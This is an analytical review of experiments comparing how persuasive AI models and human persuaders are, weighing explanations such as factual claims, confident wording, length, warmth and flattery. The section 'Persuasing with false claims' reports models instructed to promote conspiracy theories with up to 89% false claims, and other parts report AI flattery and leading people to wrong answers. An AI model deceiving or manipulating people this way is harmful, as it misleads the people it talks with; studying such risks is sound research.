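If facts are the main reason AI persuades people, they should also persuade people who read them in an article. *AI-Authored Prebunking Against Election Rumors* (Linegar, Sinclair and colleagues, 2026) tested this with 5,432 registered US voters just before the 2024 presidential election. An AI refuted a type of rumor, such as stories about dead people on the voter rolls, either in an article or through a chatbot that gave the same information. Voters then read real articles making the false claims and rated how credible they were.

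The chatbot and the article format reduced belief in the rumors by similar amounts. The chatbot appeared to increase general trust in elections more, but only one voter in ten was assigned to the article format. That was about 540 people, including some who read unrelated material. The experiment could therefore rule out a very large advantage for the chatbot, but could easily miss a small one.

A second experiment in *Just the Facts* compared a single message, which the AI wrote in response to the person's own theory, with a conversation. The message had about 79% of the conversation's effect, with an interval from 58% to 101%. Most of the persuasion therefore didn't depend on back-and-forth.

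Facts did much worse in a study of new conspiracy theories. For *Reducing belief in conspiracy theories as they unfold using large language models*, Costello, Rabb and colleagues (2026) recruited Americans in the days after two shootings, the 2024 attempt to assassinate Donald Trump and the 2025 killing of the activist Charlie Kirk. They analyzed data from 472 people with conspiratorial views about the first shooting and 1,042 with such views about the second. Some talked to an AI that argued against their theory, others read a fact-checked list of 15 pieces of information with sources, and a control group chatted with an AI about cats and dogs.

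After the Trump shooting, the conversation reduced belief by 5.6 points more than the list of 15 facts did and by 7.0 points more than the chat about pets. After the Kirk killing, the differences were 6.5 and 7.5 points. The list therefore reduced belief by only about one point more than the chat about pets.

More people quit during the conversation than while reading the list. Costello and colleagues assumed that those who quit hadn't changed their minds, but also calculated the results as if the dropouts had skewed them as much as possible. In that worst case, the conversation's lead over the list became uncertain for the Trump shooting but remained for the Kirk killing.

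The list probably failed because it wasn't written for anyone in particular. Someone who thinks a foreign intelligence service killed Kirk may learn little from a general account of the shooting. The single message in *Just the Facts* answered the reader's own reasons, and the election articles dealt with the type of rumor voters saw next. If so, a fact persuades when it addresses the person's reason for holding the belief, and a persuader can supply many facts without supplying one that does. But the conversation also took longer and required people to reply, so the experiment doesn't show whether relevance alone made the difference.

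The AI could also persuade when it had few facts. Almost nothing was known about the man who shot at Trump, and the AI devoted a smaller share of its sentences to evidence and reasoning than in conversations about older conspiracy theories. It used more of them to urge caution while so little was known, recommend credible sources and ask questions. Belief in conspiracy theories about the shooting still fell by seven points relative to the control group. Pointing out that nobody yet has the evidence is a good argument against a confident theory, but it adds little to a count of factual claims.

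The *Levers* study also found a large advantage for conversation. Talking with GPT-4o was 41% more persuasive than reading a 200-word message it had written, and for GPT-4.5 the advantage was 52%. But the study didn't match the content of the conversations and messages, and a conversation has room for many more facts than 200 words.

### Persuading with false claims

An AI can supply more evidence if it is free to invent it. In *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained* (2026), Costello, Pelrine and colleagues asked Americans to name a conspiracy theory they were unsure about. They randomly assigned an AI to argue for or against the theory, and allowed it to lie. Another AI fact-checked the theories and rated 91% of them false.

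The first experiment used a version of GPT-4o without its usual safeguards. Arguing for a theory raised belief by 13.6 points, and arguing against one lowered belief by 12.1. The difference between these effects was not statistically significant. About 27% of the AI's claims were clearly false when it promoted a theory, compared with 12% when it argued against one. People also rated its arguments for a theory as stronger and more informative than its arguments against one. The ordinary version of GPT-4o had much the same effects, raising belief by 11.9 points and lowering it by 12.9.

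In the third experiment, Costello and colleagues told the AI to use only accurate and truthful arguments. The instruction made little difference when the AI argued against conspiracy theories, where its effect was 11.0 points. When it argued for them, its effect fell to 4.6 points.

Some of that drop came from the roughly 15% of conversations in which the AI didn't argue for the theory as instructed. Belief fell by an average of 14.4 points in those conversations. When the AI followed instructions, it kept 64% of the ordinary model's effect, or a little under eight points. Failure to follow instructions therefore accounts for roughly three of the seven lost points, and the rest were lost because the AI was less persuasive even when it argued for the theory.

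The number of claims is unlikely to explain the loss. The AI made an average of 12.6 substantive claims per conversation before the truth rule and 12.0 after it, counting both sides of the argument. That average could hide a larger drop in conversations promoting conspiracies, but a likelier explanation is that true statements support a false theory less well than invented ones do. An AI that keeps to the truth while arguing that the moon landing was faked has to rely on suggestive details and leaving out context, which can still mislead people, but less effectively.

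These results fit the earlier finding that people can barely tell accurate persuaders from inaccurate ones. But falsehood doesn't seem to be persuasive in itself. In a fourth experiment, Claude Opus 4.6, Grok 4 and Gemini 3 Pro all successfully promoted conspiracy theories. Claude had the lowest share of false claims (41%) and the largest effect (23.2 points), while Gemini had the highest share (89%) and the smallest effect (16.1 points). Three models are too few to establish a trend.

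In the *Levers* study, Hackenburg and colleagues also told a model to use fabricated information. The model was no more persuasive than with the ordinary information prompt. But the instruction raised the share of inaccurate claims by only 2.5 percentage points, so this was a weak test of whether invented facts help.

### Changing what people do

The evidence that facts make an AI more persuasive is much weaker when the aim is to get someone to act. *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues, 2026) reports two experiments with 14,779 UK adults, in which AI models tried to get people to sign real petitions on subjects such as facial recognition and the treatment of pigs. To sign, people had to enter their name and email address on a separate page and agree to receive updates.

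In the first experiment, information about the issue raised support for the petition by 0.20 standard deviations, compared with 0.07 for a mixture of other prompts. But it had no such advantage in getting people to sign. It raised the share who signed by about 12 percentage points, compared with 13 for the other prompts.

The second experiment compared eight strategies. Giving information about the issue was again among the best at changing opinions, but it was the worst at getting signatures.

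| Strategy | Increase in petition signing (points) |
|---|---|
| All strategies combined, with the AI choosing among them | 23.7 |
| Making a concrete plan to act | 21.2 |
| Asking for steadily larger commitments | 20.6 |
| Information about the issue | 16.2 |

An increase of 16.2 points is still large. Facts about the issue did get people to sign, just less effectively than other approaches did.

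People's reports of how much they had learned showed a similar split. In both experiments, the versions of the AI that people said taught them more also changed opinions more, with correlations of 0.87 and 0.85. The correlations with signing were −0.15 and −0.16, neither distinguishable from zero. Because one experiment had only 15 versions and the other had eight, a moderate positive relationship with signing could still exist, and the direct comparison of prompts is stronger evidence.

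This may be largely because facts and requests to act work on different people. The effect on opinions was concentrated among people who didn't already support the petition, while the effect on signing was concentrated among those who did. Someone who already wants better lives for pigs doesn't need more statistics about farm conditions, but may need to be asked to sign now.

This complicates the interpretation of the donation contest against professional fundraisers, in which Hackenburg and colleagues told Claude to use facts about what a gift achieves. Such facts differ from facts about how serious a problem is, because someone can agree that child poverty is terrible and still doubt that 50 pence would help. Facts about what the gift achieves address that doubt.

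The petition experiment had also tested this approach. It raised signing, but so did all seven other strategies, and it was not among the top three. The researchers therefore had reason to expect impact facts to work, but little reason to expect them to work better than a good emotional appeal or a plan to give.

The donation contest therefore doesn't show that Claude beat the fundraisers by using facts. It didn't test a version of Claude that avoided facts about impact, or one that used facts about the issue instead. Claude may have won because impact facts are especially useful for raising money, or because it was better at several other things. If the second explanation is right, the AI's lead in raising money has a different source from its lead in changing opinions.

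### The change of style, and the missing human

When the AI in *Just the Facts* was barred from using facts, it turned to stories, metaphors and appeals to feeling. In 91% of its first messages under the ban, it asked people to think about those affected by the events, such as the victims of 9/11. Some believers may have found this patronizing, especially from an AI that told them they were wrong without giving a reason.

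Part of the 65% loss may therefore come from the AI using a poor substitute for facts. Costello and colleagues found hints of this in a statistical analysis, where more emphasis on harm and empathy went along with slightly smaller falls in belief. The AI tried to build rapport about as often with the ban as without it, so a loss of friendliness probably isn't the reason. The ban also covered reasoning, and an AI that could still point out contradictions might have kept more of its effect.

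None of these experiments had a human persuader. Costello and colleagues suggest that people might be as effective as the AI if they could supply comparable evidence. They cite an experiment by Boissin and colleagues (2025) to support the idea that the source matters little. In that experiment, an AI reduced conspiracy beliefs by similar amounts whether or not people thought they were talking to a human expert. But because an AI wrote all the messages, the experiment doesn't show whether a human could choose and explain the facts as well.

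Nobody appears to have run a comparable test on people by forbidding human persuaders from using facts. If debaters lost most of their effect without their three or so claims, facts would matter for people much as they do for AI, and having too few would be a good explanation for why the debaters lost. If they lost almost none of their effect, their persuasion must come from something else, and giving them 30 more facts could either help a great deal or crowd out what had made them persuasive.

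## Could confidence, length, speed or warmth explain the lead instead?

Facts help an AI persuade, but an AI may also sound more confident than a human persuader, write in a more educated style, reply faster or be nicer to talk to. Any of these traits can explain the AI's lead only if the AI has more of it than the humans do and it makes people easier to persuade.

### Confident wording

People tend to assume that someone who sounds sure is well informed, which psychologists call the confidence heuristic. To see whether it could explain Claude's lead in the quiz, Liu and colleagues counted three kinds of words in the chats. Hedges, such as "maybe" or "probably", express caution. Boosters, such as "very" or "strongly", strengthen a statement. Maximizers, such as "absolutely" or "completely", express the highest degree.

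Liu and colleagues then estimated how much of Claude's lead each kind of word might explain, which is called its indirect effect. They multiplied how much more Claude used such words than humans did by how strongly the words were associated with compliance. Claude used 0.15 more maximizers per 100 words, and each extra maximizer per 100 words was associated with 10.4 more points of compliance, so the indirect effect was about 1.5 points. They did the same for word count and emotional tone, then put all five features into one joint model.

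| Feature of the messages | Indirect effect alone (points) | Indirect effect in the joint model (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Maximizers | 1.5 | 1.4 |
| Word count | 6.5 | 4.8 |
| Boosters | 0.1 | 0.3 |
| Hedges | −0.4 | −0.2 |
| Emotional tone | −0.2 | −0.2 |

In the joint model, only maximizers had a statistically significant effect. Liu and colleagues suggest that Claude's advantage may come partly from its extremely confident claims, and that writing a lot is not enough by itself.

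The numbers support a weaker conclusion. Claude's total lead in the joint model was 7.9 points, so maximizers account for less than a fifth of it. The estimate for word count is more than three times the estimate for maximizers. It lost significance because its 95% confidence interval is wide, from −1.4 to 10.9 points, so length could explain anywhere from none of the lead to all of it.

The difference in maximizers was also probably too small to change many answers. Claude wrote about 700 words over the ten questions, so 0.15 more maximizers per 100 words comes to about one extra in the whole quiz. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that maximizers may stand in for an unmeasured feature of the AI's writing. Their list also has only eight words and leaves out "definitely", which Claude used repeatedly in the example chats they printed.

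The other signs of confidence explain even less of the AI's lead. Humans hedged about 40% more often than the AI models, and Claude used fewer boosters than the humans, but neither hedging nor boosters predicted compliance. DeepSeek used maximizers more often than Claude but was less persuasive, so confident words weren't enough to make a model more persuasive.

### Why a later contest had a different result

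Hackenburg and colleagues checked the same three kinds of words in the UK policy contests. The AI used fewer maximizers and boosters than the human persuaders. It also used fewer hedges, but adjusting for all three didn't reduce its lead. So maximizers can't explain why the AI won those contests, even if they help persuaders in general.

The type of task may explain the difference. A quiz question has a right answer that the persuader may know, so sounding certain is useful evidence. One quiz taker, for example, asked a human persuader how confident they were that New Zealand lies southeast of Australia. Nobody can know in the same way whether Britain should keep its monarchy, so certainty is less informative on that question.

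The instructions also differed between the quiz and the policy contests. In the quiz, Liu and colleagues told the AI to keep its messages short and casual, give no disclaimers and always pretend that it was guiding its partner towards the right answer, which is close to telling it to sound certain. In the policy contests, the AI persuaders were told to argue from information, which they could do without using any maximizers.

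The models were also newer, including Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 instead of Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The human opponents included trained debaters, who may sound more confident than ordinary quiz players. No experiment has changed the task, the prompt, the model or the opponents while keeping the rest the same. The task and the prompt seem the most likely causes, because both made certainty unusually valuable in the quiz, but this is a guess.

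The two results may also be compatible. Liu and colleagues didn't count factual claims, so their models couldn't separate the effect of a confident tone from the effect of supplying facts. When Claude argued that Edvard Munch painted *The Scream*, it said so with certainty, but it also described the painting and said it had sold for about 120 million at auction. If Claude's more confident chats also contained more facts, the models could have attributed the effect of those facts to maximizers.

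Word lists also miss much of what makes writing sound confident. "Injuries fell from 61 to 44" contains no maximizer or booster, yet it sounds more confident than "I'm absolutely convinced that it's safer". The hedge list from the quiz study includes "about", "roughly" and "estimated", so a persuader who gives rounded statistics can be counted as cautious.

Confident wording can increase people's trust in an AI's answers. In one experiment in *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (2024), people judged AI answers that came with explanations. They trusted an answer least when the explanation began with something like "I am not sure", more when the wording was "somewhat sure", and most when it expressed high confidence. An AI that often expressed doubt about its facts would therefore probably persuade less. But confidence could explain the AI's lead over human persuaders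 only if the humans sounded less sure than the AI, and the experiment didn't include human persuaders.

### Length and difficult language

A long, well-written message may persuade by making its author seem like an expert, whatever it contains. In the quiz, Claude's messages were much harder to read than the humans'. Liu and colleagues measured this with the Flesch-Kincaid formula, which uses word and sentence length to estimate how many years of schooling a reader needs.

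| | Claude | DeepSeek | Humans |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading grade (Flesch-Kincaid) | 8.2 | 7.1 | 3.5 |
| Difficult words per question | 17.6 | 13.5 | 2.4 |
| Share of words that were difficult | 26% | 28% | 18% |

These scores make the difference in sophistication look larger than it was. The formula adds 0.39 of a grade for each extra word per sentence, and Claude's sentences were about 5.5 words longer, so sentence length accounts for almost half of the gap. One human persuader wrote "new Zealand sounds better", which scores low mainly because it is short. A reading grade of eight also indicates ordinary adult prose rather than expert writing.

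DeepSeek's results also count against this explanation. Its writing was far more complex than the humans' and had a slightly higher share of difficult words than Claude's, but its overall compliance rate wasn't clearly better than the humans'. Reading level wasn't among the five features in the mediation models, so nobody has tested whether it accounts for any of Claude's lead.

Length has better experimental support. *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* also varied the length of the explanations. Longer explanations made people more confident in the AI's answers but no better at telling right answers from wrong ones, so people seem to take length as a sign of quality.

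However, the longer explanations also contained more information, so people may have responded to the extra claims rather than the extra words. More claims could make an answer seem better supported without helping anyone check it. The experiment therefore fits both explanations. The UK contests don't settle the question either, since the number of claims predicted persuasion better than the number of words overall, but the number of words better fitted the comparison with Constrained AI.

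If the AI won mainly by seeming like an expert, its lead should be much smaller among people who already knew a lot about the issue. Hackenburg and colleagues found a lead of 7.0 points among people at the 25th percentile of prior knowledge and 5.4 points among those at the 75th, so most of the lead remained. This is only weak evidence against the expertise explanation, because well-informed people have fewer facts left to learn, and an explanation based on facts would therefore predict some shrinkage too.

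### Speed and the chance to object

Someone being persuaded may come up with objections if they have time to think, which psychologists call counterarguing. Hackenburg and colleagues suggest that the AI's long, rapid messages may have left less opportunity for this than the humans' shorter, slower ones. When a human persuader takes a minute and a half to type one claim, the other person can use that time to find something wrong with the last one, but there is no such pause between claims when an AI sends six at once.

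People didn't have to hurry, though. The AI couldn't send another message until the persuadee had replied, and the conversation closed only if someone was inactive for four minutes. The explanation therefore depends on people choosing not to think about the AI's claims, perhaps because checking six claims is tiring or because they felt they should keep the conversation moving.

According to the elaboration likelihood model, a long-standing theory of persuasion, people change their minds either by thinking carefully about the arguments or by relying on shortcuts, such as how expert the speaker seems. Changes that come from careful thought tend to last longer, so if the AI won by preventing such thought, its effects should have faded faster than the humans' did.

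The AI's effects don't seem to have faded faster than the human persuaders' effects. At the follow-up, mostly about ten months later, the AI had kept at least as large a share of its effect, and it was still 1.5 points more persuasive, with an interval from 0.5 to 2.4.

This result makes it unlikely that the AI's effects faded much faster than the humans', but they could have faded slightly faster. If the AI had kept 14% of its original 12.9 points and the humans 17% of their 7.3, the AI would still have led by about 0.6 points, which is inside the interval. A survey after two weeks would have been a better test of how fast the effects faded, because so little was left to measure after ten months.

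Slow fading wouldn't fully support the claims explanation either, because some people may treat the AI's claims as a sign of a strong case without weighing any of them. That is also a shortcut, so the follow-up is as much evidence against this version of the explanation as it is against speed.

Costello and colleagues reanalyzed an earlier experiment in which an AI argued against conspiracy theories. People who scored higher on a test of open-minded thinking, which measures willingness to consider evidence against one's own beliefs, changed their minds more. The effect was 3.7 points larger for each standard deviation increase in score. If the AI worked by keeping people from thinking, those most inclined to think should have changed their minds less. But participants took the test about 12 days after the conversation, and some may have described themselves as open-minded because the AI had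 persuaded them.

A different experiment found that people who said they enjoy effortful thinking were the best at resisting persuasion by an AI that was often wrong. In Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026), *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, participants answered 30 reasoning questions, then discussed five of them for up to five minutes each with an advisor that often argued for a wrong answer. The two findings are consistent if careful thinkers are persuaded by good evidence and resist bad arguments, but neither shows whether a slower AI would have persuaded less.

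### Warmth, stories and flattery

An AI never gets impatient, and it may make people feel heard. Hackenburg and colleagues report that people in the donation contest rated Claude as more empathetic and more enjoyable to talk to than the professional fundraisers. This is probably the best evidence that warmth contributed to the AI's lead, but these ratings, like those of Claude's tactics, may just reflect a good overall impression of Claude.

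In 71% of the human conversations in the policy contests, the persuaders reported relying more on stories, their partner's values, or open questions and listening than on facts. The AI's lead over these conversations was 6.0 points (interval 4.4 to 7.6), and they were no more persuasive than the fact-led ones.

Neglecting warmth therefore doesn't explain why the humans lost. But the comparison doesn't clearly support facts either, because Hackenburg and colleagues don't report that the fact-led conversations did better. One reason could be that even debaters who tried to rely on facts typed only a few. The persuaders also chose their own approach, and those with a good personal story may have been right to tell it. The number of claims did predict which human persuaders were more effective, so persuaders' descriptions of their strategy may be a poor guide to how many facts they gave.

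Making an AI warmer doesn't reliably make it more persuasive. *Personalized to Persuade* (2026) varied an assistant's warmth and whether it tailored its answers to the user's context, then measured how much talking to it changed people's confidence in experts. Warmth or tailoring alone made the assistant less persuasive. With both, it was 3.6 points less persuasive than the neutral version, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Similarly, in the *Levers* study, a prompt based on sympathetic listening did worse than a plain instruction to persuade.

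A hostile setting didn't seem to reduce the AI's effect much either. Costello and colleagues told some believers in conspiracy theories that they were about to debate an AI. Their belief fell by 11.9 points, compared with 10.9 in the usual version. The experiment could have missed a difference of several points, but the AI evidently had a large effect even without a friendly, cooperative conversation.

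Flattery is harder to dismiss, because Jones and colleagues found that it had the strongest association with success of the tactics persuaders used in their reasoning quiz. Flattery may make people more agreeable, and chatbots flatter readily. But it could also be a result of success, since a persuader is more likely to write "great thinking" once the other person has started to agree. Nobody appears to have tested whether an AI that never flatters would lose its lead over humans.

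### Being an AI, talking longer and getting tired

People might defer to an AI because they think machines are knowledgeable and neutral. Jones and colleagues found that participants followed AI advisors 83% of the time and human advisors 65% of the time. In one experiment, they tested the AI's authority without arguments by having some people talk with it and showing others only a message in which it named an answer. On questions where people had been confident and right, the AI led them to the wrong answer 42% of the time in conversation and 17% of the time with the message alone. Authority may help, but most of the effect required a conversation.

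In the conspiracy experiments, the AI's effect was modestly larger among people who trusted AI more. Costello and colleagues combined three of these experiments, with 2,594 people in total, and found that the effect was 2.1 points larger for each extra point on a seven-point trust scale. People whose trust was one standard deviation below average still moved by 10.7 points.

Deference is an even weaker explanation for the UK policy contests, because people didn't know whether they were talking to an AI. Hackenburg and colleagues chose not to ask them to guess, since most people took part several times and the question could have affected their later conversations. They cite an experiment by Gallegos and colleagues (2026) in which labelling messages as AI-generated didn't make them less persuasive. In the quiz, people who mistook a human partner for an AI complied just as much as people who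 didn't.

Human likeness, conversation length and fatigue among the human persuaders don't explain the AI's lead either. The constrained AI seemed more human than the unconstrained AI and had as many turns, but it persuaded less. The human persuaders showed no sign of tiring. Jones and colleagues also found no relationship between the number of messages in a conversation with AI and how persuasive the conversation was.

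| Rival explanation | Main test so far | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Confident words | Counts of hedges, boosters and maximizers in the quiz and the policy contests | Maximizers linked to 1.4 points of Claude's quiz lead; no reduction in the AI's policy lead |
| Length as a sign of expertise | Short and long explanations of AI answers | Longer ones raised confidence, but also contained more information |
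| Difficult language | Reading grades in the quiz | Both AIs wrote more complex text, but only Claude clearly led overall |
| Less chance to object | Follow-up survey, mostly after ten months | No sign that the AI's effect faded faster |
| Warmth and stories | Human persuaders' own reports; warmer and neutral AI assistants | Personal approaches did no better than facts; warmth alone reduced persuasion |
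| Flattery | Tactics in the reasoning quiz | Strongest association with success, but cause unclear |
| Deference to AI | Conversation compared with a bare answer; trust in AI | 42% success against 17%; large effects even at low trust |
| Seeming human | Ratings of Constrained AI | More human-like but less persuasive |
| More turns | Constrained AI | As many turns as the unconstrained AI, but no lead over the debaters |
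| Human fatigue | Results over successive conversations | No decline |

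## Does the AI still lead when both sides write about equally much?

If the AI leads because it produces more text and more facts, its lead should shrink or vanish when both sides write about the same amount. A contest with one written message each is a good test, because nobody is waiting for a reply and so the AI's speed gives it no advantage. Debates with short, fixed turns are also a good test. AI held to similar limits lost its lead, but that was a single experiment.

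An AI can fit more factual claims than a person into the same space, so a small AI lead at equal length would be compatible with an explanation based on facts. That explanation would not fit a large AI lead when both sides wrote equally much and made equally many factual claims.

### An average of seven studies

*A Meta-Analysis of the Persuasive Power of Large Language Models* (Hölbling, Maier and Feuerriegel, 2025) pooled experiments that compared AI and human persuaders directly and found no overall difference. The pooled effect was g = 0.02 in the AI's favor (95% confidence interval −0.048 to 0.093). Hedges' g expresses a difference in standard deviations, which lets researchers combine studies that use different scales. If opinions on a 0 to 100 scale have a standard deviation of 25 points, the top of the interval is a lead of 2.3 points, half the AI's lead over elite debaters in 2026.

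The average comes from only seven studies, with 12 effect sizes and 17,422 participants. Hölbling and colleagues ended their search in May 2025, and the models ranged from GPT-3 to Claude 3.7 Sonnet. Seven of the 12 effects came from single messages, and five of those seven involved GPT-3 or GPT-3.5.

The results also varied far more than chance would explain. Model, conversation design and subject together accounted for about 82% of the variation between studies. In the analysis that combined all three, the AI did worse relative to humans in single messages than in conversations, by 0.49 standard deviations. The volume explanation predicts this direction, because people write much less than an AI in a live chat but not when they can take their time over a message.

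However, the joint analysis estimates six numbers from 12 results, and Hölbling and colleagues warn that the model may be fitting noise. When they looked at conversation design alone, the difference was only 0.05 and not statistically significant. The joint analysis also implies that GPT-3 models persuaded better than GPT-4 models, which is hard to believe.

The list of studies suggests why. Every Claude result came from a conversation, and every GPT-3 result came from a single message. Only GPT-4 models appeared in both formats, with political debates as the conversations and written stories about health as the single messages. The estimate for single messages therefore depends heavily on comparing two GPT-4 studies about different subjects.

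However, *Can AI Generate Useful Messages for Smoking Cessation Campaigns?* reports that a larger meta-analysis by Huang and Wang, covering 121 experiments, found no difference between AI and human communicators in changing attitudes. AI had a larger effect than people on behavior in one-way communication, but not in two-way communication. The experiments included formats such as AI newscasts, so they are weak evidence of how well a language model can argue.

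### One written message each

Most comparisons of single messages are out of date because they tested models from before 2025. *LLM-generated messages can persuade humans on policy issues* (Bai, Voelkel and colleagues, 2025) reports experiments run in late 2022 with GPT-3 and GPT-3.5. In the first experiment, the researchers asked the AI and members of the public for a message of about 200 words supporting a ban on smoking in public places. The human writers already favored the ban, and the most persuasive one won $100. A second experiment compared messages supporting a ban on assault weapons.

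The AI's messages raised support for the smoking ban by 3.6 points, and the human messages raised it by 3.4. For the weapons ban, the AI's messages raised support by 1.8 points and the human messages by 2.4. Neither difference was distinguishable from zero, and the confidence intervals rule out an AI lead of more than about two points on smoking and one on weapons.

The AI tied with the humans although it wrote slightly more, averaging 237 words to their 200. Bai and colleagues didn't count factual claims, but readers rated the AI's messages as coming from authors who were better informed (by 3.6 points) and more logical (by 3.5). They rated the human authors as more inclined to tell stories (by 9.4).

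Facts could give the AI a small advantage and the result could still be a tie if the human messages had other strengths. In a mediation analysis, the impression that the author used facts and evidence was associated with 0.4 points of extra persuasion for the AI, while the impression that the author was original was associated with 0.7 points for the humans. As in other contests, readers may have judged a message more favorably because it had convinced them.

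In 2024 Anthropic compared arguments of about 250 words written by people and by its models, on claims such as that colleges shouldn't pay athletes salaries. Its best model at the time, Claude 3 Opus, was about as persuasive as the human writers. Chen, Kalla and colleagues (2025), in *A Framework to Assess the Persuasion Risks Large Language Model Chatbots Pose*, credit Anthropic with measuring real changes of opinion but find the design unclear. Readers of the human arguments were much more likely to have taken part more than once. Anthropic also compared AI and human arguments across different claims instead of within the same claim, which could bias the result.

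Carrasco-Farré later analyzed the language of the arguments. According to *A Survey on Moral Foundation Theory and Pre-Trained Language Models* (2024), the AI used more moral language than people did, both positive and negative. *Lies, Damned Lies, and Distributional Language Statistics* (2024), another survey, adds that the AI's arguments were more complex and harder to read. Neither finding shows which side supplied more facts.

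*Persuasion with Large Language Models* (2024) reports a similar result from a test of 24 models. A single AI message moved policy attitudes by about six points, and the best models weren't significantly more persuasive than human writers.

#### A small lead in 2026

In a more recent experiment, reported in *How AI writing assistance distorts perceptions of AI users and their opinions* (Röttger, Hackenburg and colleagues, 2026), AI text did beat human text of similar length. UK adults explained their opinion on a political issue in bullet points and then in a paragraph of at least 100 words. Claude Sonnet 4, DeepSeek V3 or ChatGPT-4o turned the bullet points into a paragraph of 100 to 150 words, which the participant could edit. Both paragraphs therefore expressed the same person's opinion.

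In June 2026, 7,996 other people read some of these paragraphs and rated their agreement with the policy before and after each one. The AI-assisted paragraphs moved readers 1.4 points further than the human ones. The researchers had chosen half the pairs because the AI's version gave readers a very different impression of the writer, and half because it gave almost the same impression. The AI led by 2.9 points in the first group and had no detectable lead in the second.

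Facts may partly explain the AI's lead. In an earlier study of the full set of paragraphs, Röttger and colleagues found that readers rated the AI-assisted ones 23.4 points more informative, but only 9.5 points clearer and 7.8 points more confident. This would happen if the AI packed more facts into the same space. But the ratings are readers' impressions, and a fluent paragraph may seem more informative without containing more facts. The AI also made opinions seem more extreme, and a more forceful opinion might persuade readers more even without extra facts.

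The comparison also favored the AI in two ways. The human writers were explaining an opinion and weren't competing to persuade anyone. Röttger and colleagues left out every pair in which the writer preferred their own paragraph, which probably removed some of the best human writing. A lead of 1.4 points could easily disappear against people who were trying to persuade.

### Debates with short turns

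*On the conversational persuasiveness of GPT-4* (Salvi, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues, 2025) reports an experiment in which the humans wrote more than the AI. Between December 2023 and April 2024, 900 Americans each debated another participant or GPT-4 in writing for ten minutes. Every debate had an opening, a rebuttal and a conclusion. The researchers told GPT-4 to write only one or two sentences at each stage, so it wrote three to six sentences per debate.

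GPT-4 did at least as well as the human debaters. People who debated it had 22% higher odds of agreeing more with their opponent afterwards than people who debated a human, although the confidence interval runs from 16% lower to 77% higher. When GPT-4 also received basic facts about its opponent, such as age, education and political affiliation, the odds were 81% higher than in debates between humans, with an interval from 26% to 161%. Human debaters who received the same information did no better than those who didn't.

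Here an AI was more persuasive than people while writing less than they did, so an AI can lead without writing more. The personal information may have helped it choose better arguments, but the evidence for that has weakened. *Author Correction* (Salvi, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues, 2026) reports that the difference between GPT-4 with and without personal information was not statistically significant, with a p-value of 0.07 instead of the 0.04 first published. With only 150 debates in each condition, the experiment can't show whether personalization mattered a great deal or not at all.

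Salvi and colleagues found that GPT-4 relied heavily on logical reasoning and factual knowledge, while the humans told more stories and appealed more to similarity, support and trust. This fits an explanation based on facts better than one based on length. But the researchers didn't count claims, and GPT-4 can't have fitted many into six sentences.

Facts also had less chance to matter in these debates than they usually would in a debate about government policy. In *On the Conversational Persuasiveness of Large Language Models*, an earlier version of the paper, Salvi, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues (2024) explain that they left out topics that people couldn't debate without researching data and evidence, such as whether human activity is the main cause of climate change. The remaining topics included school uniforms and whether to keep the penny.

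These results are hard to compare with the UK contests because participants had to argue for an assigned side, and in most conditions they ended up agreeing with it slightly more than before. In the earlier version of the paper, the average shift towards the opponent was −0.22 on a five-point scale in debates between humans and +0.14 in debates with personalized GPT-4. The AI's advantage may therefore have come partly from provoking less resistance, or from its opponents arguing less hard for their own side.

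In another debate, in 2019, IBM's Project Debater, a system built before today's chatbots, argued aloud against the champion debater Harish Natarajan, with equal speaking time. The audience found Project Debater more informative, but Natarajan won the vote. This result doesn't fit the idea that whoever teaches an audience more will persuade it more. But one debate is weak evidence, and Natarajan's voice and stage presence may have helped him in a way that they couldn't in a text chat.

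### Chatbots against campaign ads

Chen and colleagues compared chatbots with videos. In their first experiment, 5,198 people either chatted with Claude 3.5 Sonnet about college fees for undocumented immigrants, watched a three-minute video of a teacher on the same subject, or watched an unrelated video. The teacher described good students who couldn't afford to attend college. The researchers chose this video because it had worked well in an earlier study.

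The chatbot moved people by 0.36 points on a five-point scale and the video by 0.35. Five weeks later the effects were 0.21 and 0.20, so they were still about equal and more than half of each remained.

The second experiment, with 5,267 people, used real campaign ads of 30 to 60 seconds about immigration, transgender rights and the minimum wage. The ads did slightly better than Claude 3.7 Sonnet on the five-point scale, by 0.06 points, and there was no difference in the share of people who supported the policy.

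At 150 spoken words a minute, the teacher's video would contain about 450 words and the ads between 75 and 150. The chatbots wrote a median of 258 words in the first experiment and 281 in the second. Claude tied with the video, which had more words than it wrote, and failed to beat the ads, which had about a quarter to half as many. The second result counts against the idea that using more words is enough to be more persuasive.

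This is less of a problem for a theory about facts, because Chen and colleagues didn't tell Claude to use many facts. Their instructions emphasized listening, compassion and building rapport by showing vulnerability, an approach that did poorly in the *Levers* study. The ads also had pictures, voices and professional editing, so the two sides differed in medium as well as in who was persuading.

*Synthetic gatekeeping in health chatbots* cites political experiments in which other AI conversations changed people's preferences between candidates more than video ads typically do.

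### Does a tie at equal length support the volume explanation?

The table shows how much each side wrote or said and how the contest ended. The word counts for the videos are the estimates above.

| Contest | Text from the AI | Text from the human side | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Salvi and colleagues, no personal information | 3 to 6 sentences | More than the AI | No clear difference |
| Chen and colleagues, teacher's video | 258 words | About 450 words | No clear difference |
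| Röttger and colleagues | 100 to 150 words requested | At least 100 words | AI ahead by 1.4 points |
| Bai and colleagues | 237 words | 200 words | No clear difference |
| Chen and colleagues, campaign ads | 281 words | About 75 to 150 words | Ads ahead on one of two measures |

These results look very different from the quiz and the UK policy contests, in which the AI wrote at least five times as much as people did and clearly led. We would expect this difference if the AI led because it wrote more, but the contests also differed in other ways that could have caused it.

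One possible explanation is the age of the models. None of the contests in the table used a model released after mid-2025, and a model that can't beat people at any length won't beat them at equal length either. Age probably isn't the whole explanation, because the same version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet that only tied with the teacher's video beat people in the quiz. But its opponents in the quiz were weaker, since they were ordinary participants typing against the clock.

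Another difference is that a single message leaves no room for an exchange. Conversation helped the AI in the *Levers* study, but losing it would remove the AI's lead only if this weakened the AI more than it weakened people. That is plausible, since an AI can answer any objection at once. The debates with GPT-4 are slight evidence against this explanation, because they kept some back-and-forth and the AI without personal information still had no clear lead.

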